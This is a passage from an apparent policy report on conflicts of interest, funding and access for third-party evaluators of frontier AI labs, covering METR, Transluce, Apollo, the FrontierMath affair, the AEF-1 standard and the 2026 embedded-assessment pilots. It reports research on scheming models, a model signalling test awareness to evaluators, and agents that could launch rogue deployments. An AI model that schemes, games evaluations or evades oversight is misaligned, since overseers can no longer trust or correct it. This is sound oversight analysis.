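METR has the strictest rule on gifts. It refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", including those an employee makes through a fund that someone else administers. Its earlier rule allowed gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Investors and former employees can still give. An Anthropic engineer with a modest number of shares therefore can't donate to METR, but Tallinn can, although he presumably holds far more.

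Staff may join with conflicts of interest that are hard to remove. METR's founder, Barnes, has described owning OpenAI shares that she could sell only at intervals and that OpenAI did not let her donate or give to a colleague. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should judge such cases by writing down the full details of the conflict, imagining that METR had published them, and asking whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would then have materially less trust in the assessment. This is a demanding test if staff apply it honestly, but it relies on people affiliated with METR to judge how an outsider would react.

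Outsiders have only part of the information they need to apply the test themselves. METR lists its donors without amounts and ends the list by thanking "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to internally siloed, that cover funding as well as unreleased models.

Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI companies and publishes the share of its revenue they provide. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, OpenAI employees provided 6% of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees provided 32%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may also charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment and requires the developer to do the same, but it had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026.

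People at two companies supplied 38% of Transluce's income, and most of it came from one of them. These donors have no editorial control, since Transluce refuses any money that carries it. But their ability to give presumably depends a good deal on the value of their shares, and a non-profit that lost a third of its income would have to cut staff or find new donors quickly. The true exposure may also be larger, because Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, which leaves out anyone who had resigned even a week before.

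Transluce has some protections against conflicts of interest. It holds no shares in AI developers, and it removes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. It also promises to state, alongside its findings on a system, whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded Transluce.

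FAR.AI charges AI companies market rates for its advice where practical, and caps revenue from for-profit developers and charities acting on their behalf at 10% of its annual total. It keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to spare a company commercial embarrassment. Its non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it refuses any agreement that would limit what it can say about public models.

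Under the cap, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income if every developer stopped being a client, far less than Transluce would lose if Anthropic's staff stopped giving. The comparison is a little unfair to Transluce, because a company can cancel a contract with one decision, while its employees each decide whether to donate. It is also incomplete, because FAR.AI's cap does not cover personal gifts from company staff.

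METR avoids both kinds of dependence but still relies on the companies for access and for free use of their models. It was not paid for its September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but it disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A disclosure policy is of little use if a funder can forbid disclosure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, discovered this with FrontierMath, a mathematics test it released in November 2024. The test consisted of hundreds of new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training.

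On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone pointed out in a post on the online forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them.

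OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and admitted Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it without running its own test.

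Epoch published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell contributors to later projects about funding and access from the start. It also decided to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could check whether a model did much worse on those than on the rest. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI had probably let the earlier version use more computing power.

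Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed any problem or score. But people who read about the 25% score in December needed to know that the company reporting it owned the questions, and most had no way of knowing. An evaluator that wants the right to disclose its funding has to insist on it before signing the contract.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a common standard, AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR and Transluce were among the first to use it. Its main clauses on independence work as follows:

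- **Clause 2.2, control.** The developer of the system under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Clause 2.3, policy.** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice.
- **Clause 2.4, disclosure.** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Specific items cover, among other things, a competitor's stake in the evaluator (item 3) and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor (item 5).

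AEF-1 prohibits control by the developer but, for most other ties, requires only disclosure. An evaluator with a serious conflict can therefore comply by reporting it, and readers have to decide how much to discount the findings.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter says that frontier companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

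People involved in the forum answered Bak-Coleman's essay by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists AEF-1's loopholes.

**Recent jobs and pending offers.** Because it says "simultaneously", the wording does not cover an evaluator who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. Bak-Coleman cites a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and worked on a report covering the company. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the researcher's former job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

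Another of Bak-Coleman's cases comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was literally correct, and METR itself disclosed the job talks on the same page. The general duty in clause 2.4 therefore seems to have brought out a conflict that the specific question missed. Disclosure is still a weak remedy here. American law bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect a company while they are negotiating a job with it, and it is hard to see why an AI evaluator should have more latitude.

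**Competitors' stakes.** Clause 2.2 concerns only the developer being tested, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaching the clause. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under item 3. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

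The text does have this gap, but it worries the public less than the others do. An evaluator funded by a rival would be tempted to be too harsh, and OpenAI could have looked up Goodfire's investors before choosing it. The forum's later letter mostly closes the gap, at least for embedded evaluators, by ruling out ownership by any frontier company, though it would presumably still allow a minority stake.

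**Family and friends.** AEF-1 specifically covers shares that belong to a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company, and no item on the checklist would catch this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts and METR's reasonable-person test arguably would, but only if the evaluator thought to mention his sister, which he would be less likely to overlook if asked a specific question.

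**Hope of future access.** Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's need to keep a company's goodwill. Disclosure helps readers tell which evaluators have a conflict, but every evaluator that needs a company's permission has this one. In its letter, the forum asks companies not to retaliate against critical evaluators, but a company can decline to renew an invitation without giving a reason.

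Clause 2.2 does not cover a donor with a large stake in Anthropic, because the donor is not the developer. Bak-Coleman objects that the stake can therefore go undisclosed. Transluce's policy is to report gifts from employees but not from investors, which leaves the same gap. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. A donor who does this no longer gets richer when the company does, but the charity's grant budget may still rise and fall with the share price, much as the OpenAI Foundation's does.

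A few lines would fix most of these gaps. The forum could add a look-back period, a question about job offers, a wider definition of family and a requirement to disclose large donors' stakes in AI companies. These changes would not remove the dependence on future access, which exists because the company decides who examines it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state regulator certified the auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to it.

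The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, leaving the rest under the old system. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- A separate technical team went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
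- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine airborne dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones. This suggests that the incentives were at fault, since reporting improved without finding more honest auditors.

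In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

Because the plants received the new rules as a package, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central pay or the repeat measurements would have achieved alone. It is still much stronger evidence than anything available on AI evaluators, because it was a randomised trial in a real market and the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

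### Proposals for choosing and paying AI evaluators

Two recent proposals would bring parts of the Gujarat reform to AI. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund into which each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. This would be $9.5 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion, which they consider similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund, under an independent non-profit, would select and pay the assessors, rotate them so that none stayed with one company for too long, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

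The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new clearinghouse, under federal oversight, that would accredit auditors, pay them from an industry fee and assign them to companies as a neutral intermediary. Private auditors would still conduct the audits, partly because, in the paper's view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

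Supporters of commercial auditors favour a more familiar arrangement. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Desai, who heads Schellman, a seller of accredited AI assurance, proposes borrowing the rules on competence, independence and quality review that the assurance profession has developed over decades.

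| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main check on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Random draw | Central pool | Repeat measurements |
| METR's current work | The company, if METR agrees | Donors | METR's own policy and published evidence |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies, through the fund | Eligibility rules and rotation |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies, through a fee | Accreditation and government oversight |
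| Commercial audit | Usually the company | Usually the company | Professional standards and accreditation |

Commercial audit is closest to the system that failed in Gujarat, where certified auditors depended on the plants for their next job. Commercial auditing also failed at the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect their work. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this model can work, but it is now backed by public inspection and legal penalties. AI auditors in the United States do not yet face equivalent inspection or penalties.

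That comparison also weakens the usual argument for non-profits. METR's donors do roughly what the central pool did for auditors in Gujarat, because they let METR survive without a company's payment. But donations don't stop a company from choosing its own evaluator, and a commercial auditor assigned by a neutral body might well be freer to criticise than a charity that the company selected.

Both proposals deal with the choice, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests this is an advantage over the present arrangement. They may not work as well in AI. The clearinghouse would rely on an opt-in fee, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out, which plants in Gujarat could not do. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start their fund, and companies that finance a fund voluntarily can threaten to leave it. A legal duty to contribute would fix both problems.

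Another difficulty is that random assignment works best with many qualified evaluators, and few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. If most of them share donors and former employers, as Bak-Coleman's map suggests, a draw would remove a company's influence over the choice but would often replace one evaluator with another that has similar ties. The remedy would be to train and fund new evaluators from outside this group, which the clearinghouse proposal also recommends.

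A poorly designed assessment scheme could make things worse, because a company could cite its favourable report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly constructed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Neither proposal clearly includes repeat measurement, a central part of the Gujarat reform. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, but this is weaker than having an independent team repeat it. Unlike the amount of dust from a chimney, the probability that a model will sabotage its developer has no correct reading, so nobody could pay evaluators for accuracy on the questions that matter most. A second team could still rerun a sample of the tests, or read the same transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions. It would need the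 same access to the company's models and records as the first.

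## What evaluators are allowed to see

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still fail if it sees too little. A charity that gets to use a chatbot for a week may well learn less about a company's safety than an evaluator with serious conflicts that can read the training records. Each company usually decides what outsiders see, through one-off contracts. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely gets to read the terms.

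### Degrees of access

Anyone who buys a subscription can test a released product without the developer's permission. These testers see the model with its safeguards on, and they learn nothing about the models the company keeps for itself.

An evaluator with more privileged access usually works through an API, a connection that lets outside software send prompts to a model running on the company's computers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, copies of a model saved during its development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most third-party evaluations of frontier models have relied on API access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers while everything else stays with the company.

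Even among evaluators with API access, some see much more than others. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and supplied the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Customers normally see at most a summary of this text. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

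Seeing a model's raw chain of thought can change how evaluators interpret a test. Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models. But Argon also wrote much more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. When asked whether it was being evaluated, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Without the raw text, Apollo would have seen the good behaviour but missed the main reason to doubt it. The greeting also suggests a problem with relying on the chain of thought, since reasoning that a model writes for an audience is weaker evidence of what it will do.

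Time also limits what evaluators can see. Apollo had access to a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days, and could read its chain of thought on only two of them.

Deeper access would cover the company's training records and records of how it uses its own models. An evaluator can use checkpoints from different stages of training to find out when an unwanted behaviour appeared, and may learn why from the training data. The records of internal use include logs of what AI agents did, warnings from the systems that monitor them and reports of past incidents. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power.

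Conversations with staff are the hardest of these to replace, because an evaluator cannot request a document that it doesn't know exists. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "tell you what you're missing."

Working inside the company doesn't guarantee full access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A remote tester with a good API connection could have done more in some respects.

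### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much of it depends on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a scale for this.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes, it is the best of current practice |
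| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks more broadly | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | How safe the full range of relevant systems and procedures is | Few assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Very little | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The two upper levels still need research. An auditor has to trust that the log of an AI agent's actions is complete, and that the model tested over an API is the one the company actually uses. Checking either independently would mean examining the company's computers, which nobody yet knows how to do securely and at a reasonable cost.

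The scale grades the evidence rather than the company, so a careless developer could get a damning report from an AAL-4 audit, and a careful one might never have had more than AAL-1. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

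### Why Apollo wants to see the training

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) Apollo turned its complaint that tests of finished models come too late into a specification. A scheming AI, in Apollo's usage, is one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo narrows this to whether a model ever tries to subvert the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. A developer who wants to continue safely should be able to make four claims:

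1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

Testing the finished model directly checks only one of these claims, the one about tests. To check what training rewarded, an evaluator needs the training records. To check how the company uses the model internally, the evaluator needs the company's logs. To judge whether anyone would notice subversive reasoning, the evaluator needs the raw chain of thought and some knowledge of who or what reads it.

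Argon's greeting to its evaluators suggests that, at least for the newest models, a good test result is not reliable evidence that the final version behaves well. A model's history may therefore matter even when the final version does well on tests.

Charnock and colleagues describe the problems that deeper access can cause companies. Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Staff have to stop other work to help them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems by supervising visitors, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor. They also argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access, since a company can guard a sensitive system better in its own building. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors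 already work on the premises in the United States, though they have legal powers that no AI evaluator has.

### The pledges of September 2026

METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 were the first trial of such an arrangement. The Hugging Face incident then made the idea popular with the companies' leaders. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

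None of them had defined the phrase in a contract, and others quickly tried to fill the gap. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter setting out five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. **Variety.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
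3. **Openness.** Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. **Protection.** The company does not punish evaluators, in court or by other means, for unflattering conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

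Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, signed the letter. So did the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, both in a personal capacity.

The condition on access gives "employee-like" a usable meaning. Ordinary employees of a security-conscious company do not see everything either, so the term's meaning depends on which employees are used for comparison. Charnock and colleagues chose almost the same benchmark, comparing evaluators with staff who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers. They would also require the company to grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told the evaluator the reason.

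OpenAI published its own list four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the list contained four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before anyone published them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is useful only if they feel free to talk, and dismissals at OpenAI soon raised doubts about whether they do. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive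 information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three answered a week later with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and posts of their own. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he was told in an exit call that the company had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three explain that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove that access when she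 asked, and that she reported the accidental click within minutes.

OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, the company said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping the promise to embed outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

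OpenAI has not published details of the violations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was part of the complaint, which overlaps with the researchers' account. Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, so a person might do the job conscientiously and still break a rule, possibly one introduced only afterwards.

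Whatever the reason, an OpenAI employee who read the news in October had grounds to be careful around evaluators. The three researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its evaluators in November.

### The four agreements of November

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The main subjects and materials, as Mowshowitz and the assessors describe them, are as follows:

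| Assessor | Subject | Length | Systems and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments planned, the first on this run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from the run |
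| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding its successes. Within the selected training run, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

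Apollo Research said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would send six people. Their four subjects match the four claims in Apollo's October paper almost exactly, so the plan as written gives Apollo the assignment it had asked for.

OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo's team to talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Von Arx read the terms to mean that only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees.

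According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is a reasonable precaution for people who will handle unreleased models. It would also allow a company to keep out someone it found troublesome, and an outsider would have a hard time telling why a person had been rejected.

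Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. METR's policy also rules out company funding. Goodfire, by contrast, is a business, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as the same kind of outside check as the other three.

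If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. This route is useful because the committee can halt a release, but the committee is part of the charity that controls OpenAI, and no outside body hears appeals.

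### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx made the same complaint about the whole programme. No evaluator has access to the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

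Ahmad's and Von Arx's descriptions are compatible. The evaluators can see sensitive material, but only what OpenAI has selected. An employee investigating a problem would normally follow it from one system to another and ask colleagues along the way, whereas Transluce needs OpenAI's approval each time it wants to extend its access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which may make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing, but Charnock and colleagues would have started from a presumption in favour of access. They also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Transluce's six weeks are too short for that, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

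The pilots best meet the Evaluator Forum letter's condition on variety, since OpenAI admitted four organisations with different skills. They partly meet the condition on openness, because Transluce can reach the board's committee and both Transluce and Apollo can describe the limits on their work. They fail the condition on access. Transluce's chief executive had endorsed that condition as a minimum two months earlier, yet his organisation accepted less. Accepting less is defensible for a pilot, which may lead to something better, but it also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the alternative is no access.

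The pilots do not fit neatly on the scale of assurance levels either. They offer more non-public information than a typical AAL-1 exercise, but AAL-2 requires a broader view of the company, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Deep access to one subject can settle a narrow claim very well, but it does not support a verdict on OpenAI as a whole.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how narrow the evaluation's scope was. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assignment. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access OpenAI had initially intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he called an attempt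 to influence decisions while talks continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

If Meinke is right, Apollo can examine at most part of the claim about training and very little of the claims about internal use and detection. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for what Apollo had set out to assess. Chen's word "initial" leaves room for more later, and talks were continuing in early December. But the two parties read the agreement very differently a few weeks after it became public, so it was probably too vague on the most important point.

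Apollo complained openly while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation, which is evidence against the view that evaluators are too friendly with the companies to criticise them. But Chen's reply gives other evaluators an idea of the consequences they may face if they complain.

### What the law requires

According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight on the grounds that the American government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups like Apollo. It therefore matters whether a company that would rather not host them has to. The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

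| Instrument | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Outside review | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Binding, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside review of models, and reports to the regulator | Voluntary code that supports a binding law, in effect since August 2025 |
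| Illinois' SB 315 | Disclosure and a yearly outside audit | Passed in 2026, with first audits unlikely before 2027 |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, which would put September's White House Accord into practice. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might apply, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire them. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its compliance with the Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but noted that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger promise of 12 September. Breaking the Accord would not be illegal, though the government could complain and perhaps withhold favours from a company that did so.

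California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which they used third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Tests of a released product would miss this information, and the public does not receive the summaries. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it.

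SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks, but only when they report a danger to certain recipients, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. METR is not one of them, so the law could give little protection to an employee who shares confidential information with an evaluator without permission, even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk and the company had invited the evaluator in.

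New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It will not require them to give outside evaluators access.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must, in the words quoted by Charnock and colleagues, "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code makes exceptions, for instance if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the company searches for a qualified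 evaluator and finds none. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared.

The European requirement is the closest thing to a general duty of outside testing now in effect, but it focuses on the model. An evaluator with good API access could probably do the required testing without seeing the company's monitoring records or speaking to its staff, which would leave most of Apollo's four claims unexamined.

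Illinois's SB 315 goes further in this respect. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". By default, an Illinois law passed in the spring takes effect on the following 1 January.

A compliance audit has to cover the company's conduct as well as its models, so the auditor will presumably need internal records. But its purpose is to check whether the company has met the law's requirements, so if a developer writes an undemanding framework and follows it, the auditor may have little to report. The company also hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat.

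## What gets published, and what a reader can infer

A company that gives evaluators access usually keeps some control over what they publish, so readers have to guess how far the published findings differ from what the evaluators know. Two METR projects from 2026 make this process unusually easy to follow, because METR described the terms as well as the results.

### How a finding reached the Frontier Risk Report

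METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it very robust. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

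Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a range of non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies could not veto the report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

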